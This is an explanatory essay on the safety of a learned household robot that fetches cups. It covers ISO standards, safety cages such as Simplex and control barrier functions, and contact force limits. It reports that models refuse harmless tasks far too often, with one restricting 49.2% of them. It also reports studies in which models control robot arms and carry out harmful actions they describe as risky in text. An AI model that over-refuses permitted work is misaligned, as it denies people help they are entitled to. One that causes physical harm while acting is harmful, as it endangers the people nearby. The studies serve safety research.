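The best argument that existing standards are enough is that the learned part can be kept outside the safety functions. The learned policy would choose the cup robot's route, the path of its arm and its grip. A separate programmed controller with its own sensors would hold the base below 1 m/s, limit the force of the arm and trigger a protective stop when someone comes too close. Only that controller would need a performance level, which engineers know how to calculate. Nobody would have to run the robot for three million hours to count the policy's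 mistakes, because the controller would stop the robot before a mistake could break someone's hip.

Standards bodies already recognise this arrangement. The scope of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, includes using safety functions without AI to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. ISO and IEC are now drafting requirements for the same arrangement, according to DIN's project page for the planned ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, *Artificial intelligence*. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series was still unfinished in spring 2026. Voting on a committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

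### A guided vehicle with and without AI

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a short technical report also known as ISO/TR 22100-5, gives the boldest official version of the argument. It concludes that the method of ISO 12100, on which ISO 13482 is based, can "completely" address the risks of AI in machinery, provided the maker deals with them within the intended use and limits it has specified.

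One of ISO's examples is a laser cutter that learns how to lift finished parts out of a metal sheet. When the machine fails to lift a part and then succeeds on a second attempt, the data can help every other machine of the same type, so behaviour keeps changing across the fleet. ISO sees no new hazard, because guards keep people away from the cutting table. This reasoning doesn't apply to the cup robot, which works without guards.

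A closer example is the automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that carries loads around a plant. ISO compares a vehicle without AI, which follows fixed routes mostly separated from people, with one that uses AI to choose its routes and speeds in areas where people work.

| Step in the risk assessment | Vehicle without AI | Vehicle with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of use | Fixed routes | Variable routes and speeds |
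| Limits of space | Known movements and known contact with people | Movements vary within a set boundary; contact with people inside it is not known in advance |
| Speed | Fixed | Varies within set limits |
| Brake wear | Predictable | Partly predictable |
| Hazard | Collision | Collision |
| Sources of risk | Speed, mass, shape, load, braking and so on | The same, plus higher speed and acceleration, sudden turns and tight spaces |
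| Protection | Guards | Sensors that make the vehicle slow down, stop or change route; a speed low enough for contact to be harmless |

The right-hand column fits the base of the cup robot almost exactly. The maker no longer knows the route, but still knows the boundary and the top speed, and can choose brakes and sensors for the worst case of 150 kg moving towards a person at 1 m/s. This doesn't require knowing why the AI chose a particular route. The argument is sound for collisions, and a manufacturer could use it under ISO 13482 without any new clause on learning.

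The comparison is weaker evidence about AI in general, because ISO adds the AI and removes the barriers at the same time. A programmed vehicle in the same open hall would also need sensors in place of guards, so readers can infer little from the table about what learning itself adds. ISO also notes that the risk estimate covers only collisions. It therefore omits other risks that matter for a personal care robot, such as handing someone the wrong object.

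The scope narrows the conclusion further, because ISO excludes machines whose AI is designed to act beyond specified limits, with possibly unpredictable effects. It also excludes AI inside safety systems, such as safety-related sensors. The word "completely" therefore applies only if the maker can set limits that cover every relevant hazard and enforce them without AI. Speed is easy to limit this way, but ISO's examples don't show whether the same can be done for everything a household robot might do with a cup.

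### Where the cup robot's parts belong

ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a finer classification as an example, not a requirement. It sorts each use of AI by usage level, which describes how the AI relates to the safety functions. The right-hand column below applies the definitions to the cup robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A learned person detector triggers the protective stop |
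| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A learned model checks the laser scanner for faults |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system; the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI tool generates the code for the protective stop |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system; no automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety functions, but able to affect them indirectly | Learned navigation changes how often the robot has to stop |
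| D | Outside the safety functions and unable to affect them | A learned speech model on a separate processor reads out the weather |

The other axis is the technology class, which depends on the methods available for showing that the AI is safe enough. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology can be shown to be safe enough only with requirements and methods beyond those standards, and no known methods are sufficient for class III. A single component may contain technology from several classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards text puts the software libraries that run a neural network in class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be in class II or III.

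In 2024, ISO and IEC knew of no suitable set of requirements for class III technology at levels A1 to C. At level D, a manufacturer can apply the existing standards whatever the class. A manufacturer who cannot get the learned policy out of class III therefore needs level D for the separation argument to work. Level D is also the only level that allows the AI to keep learning in use.

The level for person detection depends on the design. A learned camera model that triggers the protective stop is at level A1. If a laser scanner triggers the stop and the camera model only makes the robot slow down a little earlier, the model is at level C, provided the risk is acceptable even when the model misses someone. Level C includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical.

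Learned navigation is also at level C, as the next part explains. Grasping is harder to classify. If a separate program limits the grip force, clumsy grasps may activate that limit more often, which again means level C. But the choice of which cup to pick up, and whether to hand it over, may not affect any safety function. If the software is well segregated, that choice would be at level D, the least demanding level, even when the cup contains scalding tea.

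This follows from the classification's purpose. TR 5469 deals with safety functions, which belong to the second of the three risk-reduction steps, and gives no method for using AI in inherently safe design or user information. For performance limitations, where nothing has broken but the function isn't good enough, it refers readers to ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles. A manufacturer who used only the classification could conclude that the robot's choice of drink needs no further attention.

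### More work for the safety function

TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate, meaning how often a safety function has to act. A policy that steers carelessly will trigger the protective stop far more often than one that steers carefully.

Suppose the stop fails to prevent contact once in 10,000 demands, because people occasionally step in closer than the braking distance or swing a foot over the scanner's beam. If the policy causes two demands a day, or 730 a year, the expected result is one contact in about 14 years. If the family rearranges the furniture and the same policy then causes 40 demands a day, or 14,600 a year, the expected result is about three contacts every two years. The safety function works as well as before, and its performance level would not reflect the increase in contacts because it covers dangerous failures per hour, not people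 missed per approach.

The numbers are invented, but learned navigation could plausibly place many demands on the safety functions. Many of the collisions and safety interventions in the NavWAM tests would have triggered a protective stop.

A manufacturer can measure the demand rate in trials, design the stop for a pessimistic rate, and add a simple counter that parks the robot after, say, five stops in an hour. The counter needs no AI and would bring navigation closer to level D. The demand rate is therefore a reason to test the policy and the safety function together, but it doesn't refute the argument for keeping them separate.

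### Harm without crossing a limit

Hot tea is a more serious problem. Suppose the cup robot gently picks up a mug of freshly boiled tea from the kitchen counter, drives to the armchair at half its top speed and stops at the correct distance. It extends its arm slowly and lets go when it detects a pull. The user's hands are too weak to hold the mug, and the tea spills into the user's lap. The conventional controller does not intervene, because speed, distance and force stay within their limits throughout.

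In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of harm, using hazard categories drawn partly from ISO 13482. They paired each safe task with an unsafe one that needs much the same movements, such as handing a baby a toy and handing a baby a knife. They trained π0, a vision–language–action model, on safe tasks only and ran it on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby and 100 trials per condition. The arm completed 89% of the safe handovers and 82% of the unsafe ones. Across five groups of tasks, completion averaged 46.0% for safe tasks and 39.6% for unsafe ones.

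A limit on speed or force cannot block one handover and allow the other, because the movement is the same. Better training on ordinary tasks doesn't help either. In simulation, all four models tested completed more of the unsafe tasks as they became better at the safe ones.

The researchers then added demonstrations in which the robot turns back before doing harm. This fairly simple change cut unsafe completions on the real arm from 39.6% to 0.4%, while safe completions stayed at about 47%. However, the demonstrations came from the same scenario generator as the tests, so the result is weak evidence about dangers that nobody thought to include. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in tasks whose safe and unsafe versions look alike, including handovers to a baby.

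### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

A general AI model might do better than a policy trained only on movements, because its training text covers scalds and children. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests models for this kind of common sense, such as the rule that a hot cup of coffee should not go to a child, using questions based on injury reports from American hospitals. Given a written scene, three leading models of the time picked the most likely type of injury in 92.3% of cases on average. Judging how a proposed action would change the risk was harder, and the best score was 74%. The models were also worse at recognising risks in video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. A home robot has to work from camera images, so the written scores overstate how well these models would recognise danger in a home.

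Newer models often recognise a danger when someone asks about it, then cause the harm anyway. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general models that controlled a simulated robot arm through commands such as pick and place. The 91 household scenes included one with a cat in the path of a microwave door. When asked whether the instructions were risky, ten of the twelve models said yes for more than 87% of them. When they controlled the arm, the models together refused in 27.3% of episodes, caused harm in 37.4% and failed for other reasons in the rest. Among the models that could do the tasks well, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the least harmful, but they still caused harm in 23.8% and 26.0% of episodes respectively.

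The worst results were for poisoning, where the models were told to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or kitten. They refused only 6.7% of the time and caused harm in 61.1% of episodes. Placing a bottle doesn't require a fast or forceful movement. In about half of all harmful episodes, the models' notes failed to mention the victim or the danger.

These figures probably overstate the danger from a finished product. The researchers' instructions to the models did not mention safety, whereas a manufacturer's surely would. Adding a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. The simulator also counted a dangerous arrangement as harm and did not model burns or poisoning.

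The gap between words and actions also appears on real hardware. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five dangerous tasks, most of which sound ordinary, such as putting a can on a burner when the can holds compressed air. Seven models refused 73% of written requests for instructions. Six of them then controlled a real two-armed robot by choosing positions for its grippers, and refused in 18% of 612 trials. Models complied with the burner request in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these hazards in writing. The overall percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks, because there were only five, each with one wording.

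A safe alternative is sometimes better than refusing. A good carer would put the tea on a table to cool, or use a mug with two handles. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested whether 23 language models find such alternatives. For instance, a robot that has to put down a knife near a child can leave it on the table or shut it in a drawer. Their results show that skill at planning is a poor guide to safety. The model that planned best failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous in about 28%. Among 18 open models of very different sizes, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share that avoided the danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. Three proprietary reasoning models avoided the danger more often, at 71% to 81%.

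*ConceptBot* (2025) tested whether a robot would pour hot tea into a plastic cup or a ceramic mug. One planning module working alone succeeded only 30% of the time, because it tended to choose the plastic cup as the closer match to the request for a "cup". The complete system, which also works out the properties of objects, succeeded in 76% of risk-related tasks, compared with 44% for the module alone.

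A cautious model has the opposite problem of restricting harmless tasks. In *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, chose the right response, identified the risk and proposed a suitable next step in 56.1% of tasks with a single image and 61.5% of those with a sequence. It never simply went ahead with a task that it should have refused, but it unnecessarily restricted 49.2% of the harmless tasks with a single image. If the cup robot hesitated over every second glass of water, its users might fetch the glass themselves, which is a risk for someone with poor balance.

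Models have become better at refusing hazardous instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that they rejected only 5–10% of such instructions in SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test in simulated homes. In the study by Chang and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each refused 72.2%. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but even the recent rates are far below what anyone would accept from a protective stop.

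### Giving the hot drink its own safety function

A defender of the existing standards could reply that the tea accident is the manufacturer's fault. ISO's example robot handles nothing very hot, and the manufacturer should have enforced that limit. The manufacturer could put a temperature sensor in the gripper and write a short program that stops the robot from lifting a hot mug. A separate safety function with no AI in it would then protect against scalding, and the policy could still choose cups.

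Keeping the learned part outside the safety functions works for any hazard that somebody has identified and a simple sensor can measure. It does not work for a bottle of pills left within a grandchild's reach, because the robot has to recognise the pills and the child and work out what the child can reach. In practice, that takes a learned model.

This matters more when the robot is allowed to do more things. If the cup robot only fetches cold water from a dispenser, a few conventional safety functions may cover the serious hazards. A robot like NEO could pick up almost anything in the house. Its maker can restrict it to a short list of objects and places, but the robot then loses much of what customers are paying for. Or the maker can rely on the learned model to detect the pills, which makes the model a protective measure, so it is no longer outside the safety functions.

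## How does a safety cage hold a learned controller?

A conventional program can't recognise a bottle of pills, but it can limit how fast the cup robot drives and how close it comes to a person. Limits like these define the robot's safety envelope, the set of speeds, distances, forces and other states or commands that its manufacturer permits. A safety cage is the software or hardware that keeps a learned policy inside the envelope while the robot runs.

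The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes two main designs. In one, a monitor watches for danger and gives control to a simpler backup. In the other, a supervisor leaves the policy in control but restricts its commands.

### Why a distance limit is not enough

A safety cage must often act before the robot reaches the edge of its envelope, because cutting the motors at the edge would be too late. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it will. They therefore count a state as safe only if the controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on.

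The cup robot brakes from 1 m/s in 30 cm. If it slows down evenly, its deceleration is about 1.67 m/s², because the stopping distance is v²/(2a) for speed v and deceleration a. With a table leg 20 cm ahead, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 1.67 × 0.2), or about 0.82 m/s. At 1 m/s, no command can prevent the collision, even though the robot has not yet touched the leg. ISO and IEC note in TR 5469 that with a moving machine, the monitor has to step in while the backup can still reach a safe state.

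### Switching to a backup controller

The best-known switching design is the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) as a way to upgrade factory and defence software while it was running, even if the new software contained errors. Researchers now use it for machine learning too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as a complement to testing when a learned system cannot be completely verified.

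Simplex has three parts. The first is a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, which in the cup robot would be the learned policy. The second is a backup controller simple enough to verify, such as one that brakes or slowly follows a fixed route. The third is a decision module that chooses between the two controllers many times a second.

In the basic version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the policy outputs a command, and the decision module calculates where the robot would be one step after executing it. If the backup could still keep the robot safe from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over at once. The robot starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, and every command that passes the check leads to another such state, so the backup can always keep the robot safe, however bad the policy's next command is.

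Engineers can work out the set of recoverable states in advance, which leaves the robot little to compute but becomes very hard for complicated machines. Alternatively, the robot can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from each proposed state while operating. This works better in changing surroundings but requires an accurate forecast of the manoeuvre.

The same arrangement can protect against a human controller. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn and the aircraft went into a dive. Its collision avoidance system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The backup was a single fixed manoeuvre, which made it easy to verify in advance and for pilots to understand.

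A monitor can also check the policy's inputs for problems, such as camera images unlike those in the training data. According to BIS, simple boundaries on the inputs are unlikely to find the gaps in that data, and networks often fail silently by giving wrong answers with high confidence. Checking speed and distance prevents collisions more dependably, because it catches a dangerous command whatever caused it.

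The decision module must also determine when to return control to the learned policy. If it does so as soon as the robot is safe, the policy may repeat the same bad command, and the robot will jerk as control switches back and forth. Engineers call this switching chatter. One remedy is to keep the backup controller in charge for a minimum time.

### A caged policy on a delivery robot

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) put a Simplex cage around a learned controller for a wheeled delivery robot. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path because it was meant for a 2 m wide pavement. The backup was a conventional path follower with a top speed of 0.5 m/s. They tested a fully trained policy and one they deliberately made bad by cutting its training short. The results below come from 30 simulated runs per controller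 on a track with square corners.

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly trained policy alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Badly trained policy in the cage | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained policy in the cage | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Another conventional path follower | 0.73 m | 0.95 m/s |

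The cage kept even the bad policy within the limit. But the caged robot was hardly faster than the backup alone, so the learned policy contributed almost nothing on this track. One reason is that the backup, once active, stayed in control for at least 12.45 seconds. A different conventional controller kept to the limit at almost twice the speed. On a gently curving track, the cage did not need to intervene when the fully trained policy was driving, and the policy drove about as fast with the cage as without it.

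The 0.94 m deviation also shows that verifying even a conventional backup depends on the conditions chosen for the analysis. The researchers had simulated the backup about 1.19 million times, from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. From the states in which the cage relied on the backup, the largest simulated deviation was 0.68 m. The robot went further because the sharp corners created situations that the simulations had not covered, and it stayed within 1 m only because there was some margin to spare.

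### Correcting each command

The second design changes the policy's command by the smallest amount that keeps the robot in its envelope. This is often done with a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from the boundary. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes such filters around vision–language–action models for robot arms, without changing the models.

Let d be the distance in metres between the cup robot and a person, and suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m away. Hielscher, Heuer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Using Fast Embedded Model Predictive Control for Human-Aware Predictive Robot Navigation*, used this distance in a planner designed with ISO 13482 in mind. The barrier function is

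h = d − 0.5.

The function h is positive inside the envelope, zero on the boundary and negative outside. If the person stands still and the robot drives straight towards them at speed v, h decreases at rate v, so dh/dt = −v.

The filter limits v to at most h per second. A robot with h = 0.8 m may approach at up to 0.8 m/s, and one with h = 0.1 m at only 0.1 m/s. In the worst case the robot always drives at the limit, so dh/dt = −h, which gives h(t) = h(0)e^(−t), with t in seconds. Since h approaches zero but never reaches it, the robot never comes within 0.5 m.

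Now suppose the person is 1.3 m away and the policy commands 1.2 m/s, which a network can output even though it exceeds the cup robot's top speed. Here h = 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, so the filter chooses the speed v that minimises (v − 1.2)² while keeping v ≤ 0.8, which is 0.8 m/s. If the policy had commanded 0.3 m/s, the filter would have left the command unchanged.

If the policy keeps commanding 1.2 m/s, after one second h has fallen to about 0.29 m. The robot is then 79 cm from the person and moving at 0.29 m/s. A Simplex cage with full braking as its backup could let the robot drive at 1 m/s until it was 80 cm away and then brake hard. The barrier function gives a smoother approach, which someone with poor balance would probably find less alarming.

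A person who walks towards the robot changes the result. At 1.6 m/s, they reduce the distance even if the robot stands still, so dh/dt = −(v + 1.6). The same rule now requires v + 1.6 ≤ h, and at 1.3 m this gives

v ≤ 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8.

The minus sign means the robot must retreat at 0.8 m/s. It may stand still only if the person is at least 2.1 m away, and may drive forwards at 1 m/s only if they are at least 3.1 m away.

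At 1.1 m the robot would have to retreat at 1 m/s, its top speed. At any shorter distance, no command it can carry out satisfies the rule. For the guarantee to hold, Hobbs and colleagues require that the machine have at least one possible command that meets the constraint from every state in the envelope. The cup robot can't stay 0.5 m away from someone who keeps walking towards it faster than it can reverse. A wall or another person behind it may also block its retreat.

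A real filter handles several directions and hazards. It has an inequality for each hazard and, many times a second, searches among the commands that satisfy them all for the one closest to the policy's command. This takes more computing than a switch, and the filter needs a rule for what to do when no command satisfies every inequality.

### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation above left out reaction time and assumed the robot could change speed instantly. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, covers a less demanding method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down so it can stop before a person gets too close. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for the highest permitted speed.

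The formula comes from adding the distances the robot and the person can travel towards each other before the robot stops. If the robot drives at speed v for a reaction time T and then brakes at rate a, it covers vT + v²/(2a). A person walking towards it at speed w covers w(T + v/a) in that time. The sum must not exceed d minus the minimum distance.

Parma and colleagues assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s and braking at 2.5 m/s². With these values and a minimum distance of 0.5 m, a robot 1.3 m from the person may drive forwards at 0.61 m/s. The earlier rule made the robot retreat because it required the robot to maintain the distance indefinitely. The new rule requires only that the robot has stopped by the time the gap shrinks to 0.5 m, and it doesn't cover someone who then walks into the stationary robot.

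Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the permitted speed depends on them.

| Assumption at a distance of 1.3 m | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| Values above | 0.61 m/s |
| Braking at 1.67 m/s², like the cup robot | 0.45 m/s |
| Sensor overestimates the distance by 20 cm | 0.41 m/s |
| Person approaches at 2.5 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| Reaction time of 0.5 s | 0 |

The last result follows because someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers the whole 0.8 m between their starting point and the limit in half a second, so the robot must already be standing still. A filter set for a delay of 0.15 s when the true delay is 0.5 s would let the robot drive at 0.61 m/s, and its calculation would look correct.

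Reliable sensing is the hardest assumption to justify in a home. The planner by Hielscher and colleagues commands a protective stop if it can't finish its calculation in time or finds no safe path, and in their simulations it did so on every harmful occasion. But they assume that people's positions are reliably known. A child hidden behind the sofa would be missing from the calculation, so the cage would not keep the cup robot 0.5 m away from that child. If someone steps out of a doorway 0.7 m in front of the robot while it is driving at 1 m/s, it will stop 0.4 m from them at best, whatever the filter commands.

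### Filters on robot arms near people

Parma and colleagues built a barrier function from the speed and separation limits of ISO 10218. It predicts the smallest distance between arm and person during an emergency stop, using the person's measured acceleration as well as their speed. The arm followed a programmed pick-and-place routine, so the study tested the cage and not a learned policy. They ran each of three controllers in simulation for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours) with the same recorded human movements.

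| Controller | Laps completed | Path points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limit | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% |
| Barrier function, slows down and stays near the path | 789 | 92.9% |

With the standard speed limit, the arm spent most of its time stopped or nearly stopped. With the barrier function that let it leave the path, the arm completed the most laps but missed over a third of the points, and it swung into the operator's workspace while avoiding the operator. A cup robot like this would often fail to deliver the cup. Slowing down near the path was the best compromise.

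The researchers then ran the third controller on a real UR10e arm, a common industrial model, while tracking a person live. At times the predicted distance fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person. The arm was already braking or starting to turn away, but it couldn't reverse immediately. The researchers suggest a larger minimum distance to allow for errors in estimating human motion. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" therefore holds only if people move as the model assumes, with constant acceleration while the arm stops.

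The control program also missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each time, the controller repeated its previous command, which is probably harmless for one cycle. But the program ran in Python on a desktop processor. A manufacturer that relied on such a filter as a safety function would need to show that the sensors, computer and software together reach the required performance level.

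Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested learned policies on a real arm in tasks closer to personal care. The arm sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork with food into a mouth. The measured feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. Each test had 30 runs.

Their cage works like Simplex, with braking as the backup. The policy produces a short sequence of movements, and the cage joins these into a path. It then checks whether the arm could follow the next part of the path and still stop safely, given every position the person could reach within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. If so, the arm continues; otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check. The arm always stays on its intended path as it slows down or stops.

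Without the cage, the policies completed 79% of runs on average, but they broke the safety limits in every run and were outside them 56% of the time. With the cage, they never broke the limits and still completed 80% of runs, so it did not measurably reduce task completion.

With a barrier function as the safety filter, the policy completed only 43% of runs on the sorting task, compared with 80% with braking along the path. The barrier function pushed the arm sideways, away from the person, into positions that did not appear in the training data, and the policy often couldn't recover from this distribution shift. Braking avoided the shift because the policy used only camera images and joint angles, not speed readings, so its inputs were much the same whether the arm moved slowly or quickly.

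This doesn't make switching the better design in general. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a switching filter kept a robot arm from spilling but made it stall more often, while a barrier function, itself learned in this case, interfered less with the task. Path-following brakes also suit moving obstacles better than stationary ones, which is a weakness in homes. If someone sits down in the robot's way, the robot will wait until the policy produces another path.

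### Is a caged robot too slow for a home?

The main objection to safety cages is that their limits are based on the worst thing anyone nearby might do. The cup robot's cage has to allow for the person in the armchair jumping up and walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. Under the barrier rule worked out above, the robot may drive at full speed only if nobody is within 3.1 m. In a living room of 4 by 5 metres with a person in the middle, only the extreme corners are that far away. BIS similarly warns that simple limits can "overly inhibit" a learned component until it merely imitates the limiter, which is roughly what happened to the caged delivery robot on the square track.

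Slowness alone is a fairly weak objection. At half speed, the cup robot needs 16 seconds instead of 8 to bring water from a kitchen 8 m away, and few people would mind. They would mind more if the robot stopped whenever someone shifted in their chair, or backed away as they reached for the cup. To hand over the cup, the arm must come much closer than 0.5 m, so it needs limits on contact force instead of distance.

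People also switch off safety systems that annoy them. The developers of the F-16 system ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. To decide how late the system should act, the developers asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. A robot manufacturer could run a similar test by asking older people to say when an approaching robot makes them uncomfortable.

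Engineers can also make the envelope less restrictive without making it less safe. The simulated arm completed 789 laps instead of 41 mainly because its filter predicted human motion better and let the arm move slightly off its path. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave Simplex several backup controllers, so that the learned controller can operate wherever at least one of them could recover. Choosing among them took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

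*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that a policy trained by trial and error inside a sufficiently permissive safety filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. In simulated tests, there were no violations during training, and final results were at least as good as without the filter. This is a good answer to the claim that cages always reduce performance, and a reason to train a policy with its cage already in place. It doesn't help much in a crowded kitchen, where the best safe policy may itself be slow and poor sensors may rule out a permissive filter.

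On this evidence, the objection applies more to crude cages than to cages in general. These experiments don't establish how much a good cage would slow down a home robot, because they took place in simulations and laboratories, with a few well-defined tasks and usually one person.

### Why the policy can change while the cage stays the same

The safety argument for a cage does not depend on any assumption about the policy. The barrier filter limits the cup robot to 0.8 m/s at 1.3 m whether the policy commands 1.2 m/s or 12 m/s, and the limit still holds after the policy's software is updated. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers need not reverify the cage when they change the controller inside it.

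This was the original purpose of Simplex. Sha and colleagues demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a computer keeps moving its base. They invited the audience to change the control software while it was running and to add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve control but not make it worse.

They also described a cautious way to install new software. The new module first receives live data and calculates commands, which the system checks but does not use. The system switches over only when the new module's output has settled, and the old module stays available until then. A manufacturer could use this method to run a new policy in the cup robot for a week while the old policy still controlled the robot.

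The argument works only if the policy can't bypass the cage. In the design by Sha and colleagues, a faulty module can't overwrite other modules' memory, and all its commands to the hardware go through the safety unit. The safety unit can also have priority on the processor, so that a runaway module can't delay it. This matters for learned policies because new versions are often larger. If a bigger network on a shared processor increased the cage's reaction time from 0.15 to 0.5 seconds, the cage would let the robot move at 0.61 m/s where it should stand still. An update that let the robot carry heavier objects could similarly lengthen its braking distance. Either change would mean that the cage's proof no longer applied, even though its code was the same.

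Even a valid proof covers only the limits in the envelope. A new policy might spill tea at a permitted speed, trigger the protective stop 40 times a day instead of twice, or fail at its task whenever the filter corrects it, as the block-sorting policy did. The manufacturer can keep the proof that the robot stops in time, but has to retest the cage with the new policy.

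## What if the robot must touch or support a person?

Handing over a cup, feeding, dressing and helping someone out of a chair all require contact. For these tasks, the safety envelope has to limit force, pressure and speed instead of distance.

ISO 13482 allows a robot to touch a person in any way the manufacturer permits. It defines a safety-related force limit as the greatest force that a point on the robot can exert on a person without creating an unacceptable risk. The space in which a person's presence triggers a protective stop can change with the task, so the cup robot could shrink it around the gripper during a handover. But these definitions contain no numbers, and ISO had no exhaustive injury data in 2014, so a manufacturer has to find force limits elsewhere and justify them.

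### From a force limit to a speed limit

The obvious source of contact limits is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It gives a maximum force for each region of the body and a formula that converts this force into a speed. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the formula step by step and reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted the limits unchanged.

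The model treats the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the person's body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. Because the total momentum stays the same, the common speed is m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The two masses then have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is

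½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is the effective mass of the collision, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. The missing energy is now in the spring, and a spring under force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two expressions equal gives

F = v√(μk).

Suppose the cup robot is standing still and its arm bumps into the user's chest while reaching forward. The arm's moving parts weigh 9 kg and the full cup weighs 0.5 kg. ISO/TS 15066 counts half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, so m_R = 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 kg. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's values for the body. For the chest, m_H is 40 kg, k is 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and the force limit is 140 N. This gives

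μ = (5 × 40)/(5 + 40) ≈ 4.44 kg

and F = v√(4.44 × 25,000) ≈ 333v. At 1 m/s, the arm would hit the chest with 333 N.

The 140 N limit applies to sustained pressure. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much, or 280 N, so the arm may move at 280/333 ≈ 0.84 m/s. If the arm might keep pressing, a cautious manufacturer would use 140 N and halve the speed. The table applies the sustained limits to the same arm.

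| Body region | Force limit | Stiffness | Body mass in the model | Highest speed of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.16 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.42 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.52 m/s |
| Lower arm | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 0.67 m/s |
| Neck | 150 N | 50 N/mm | 1.2 kg | 0.68 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.70 m/s |

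The arm is allowed to hit the neck faster than the chest because the model assumes that a neck or hand is light and free to move away. A hand lying on an armrest can't move away when the gripper comes down on it. Zanella and colleagues treat this as an infinite body mass, so μ becomes the robot's full 5 kg and the highest allowed speed falls from 0.70 to 0.23 m/s. They note that the specification's own formula does not explicitly cover this case. Engineers can therefore reach different answers from the same text, and *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how to interpret the specification, sets out four ways to interpret it for a brief impact on a trapped body part.

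The formula also shows why contact limits suit the arm much better than the base. If the 150 kg robot rolls into someone's shin at 1 m/s, all of it moves together, so its mass should not be halved. With the specification's values for the lower leg (75 kg and 60 N/mm), μ is 50 kg and the force is about 1,700 N. The limit is 130 N, or 260 N for a short impact, so the base still has to keep its distance or move very slowly.

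### Whose pain, and from what shape?
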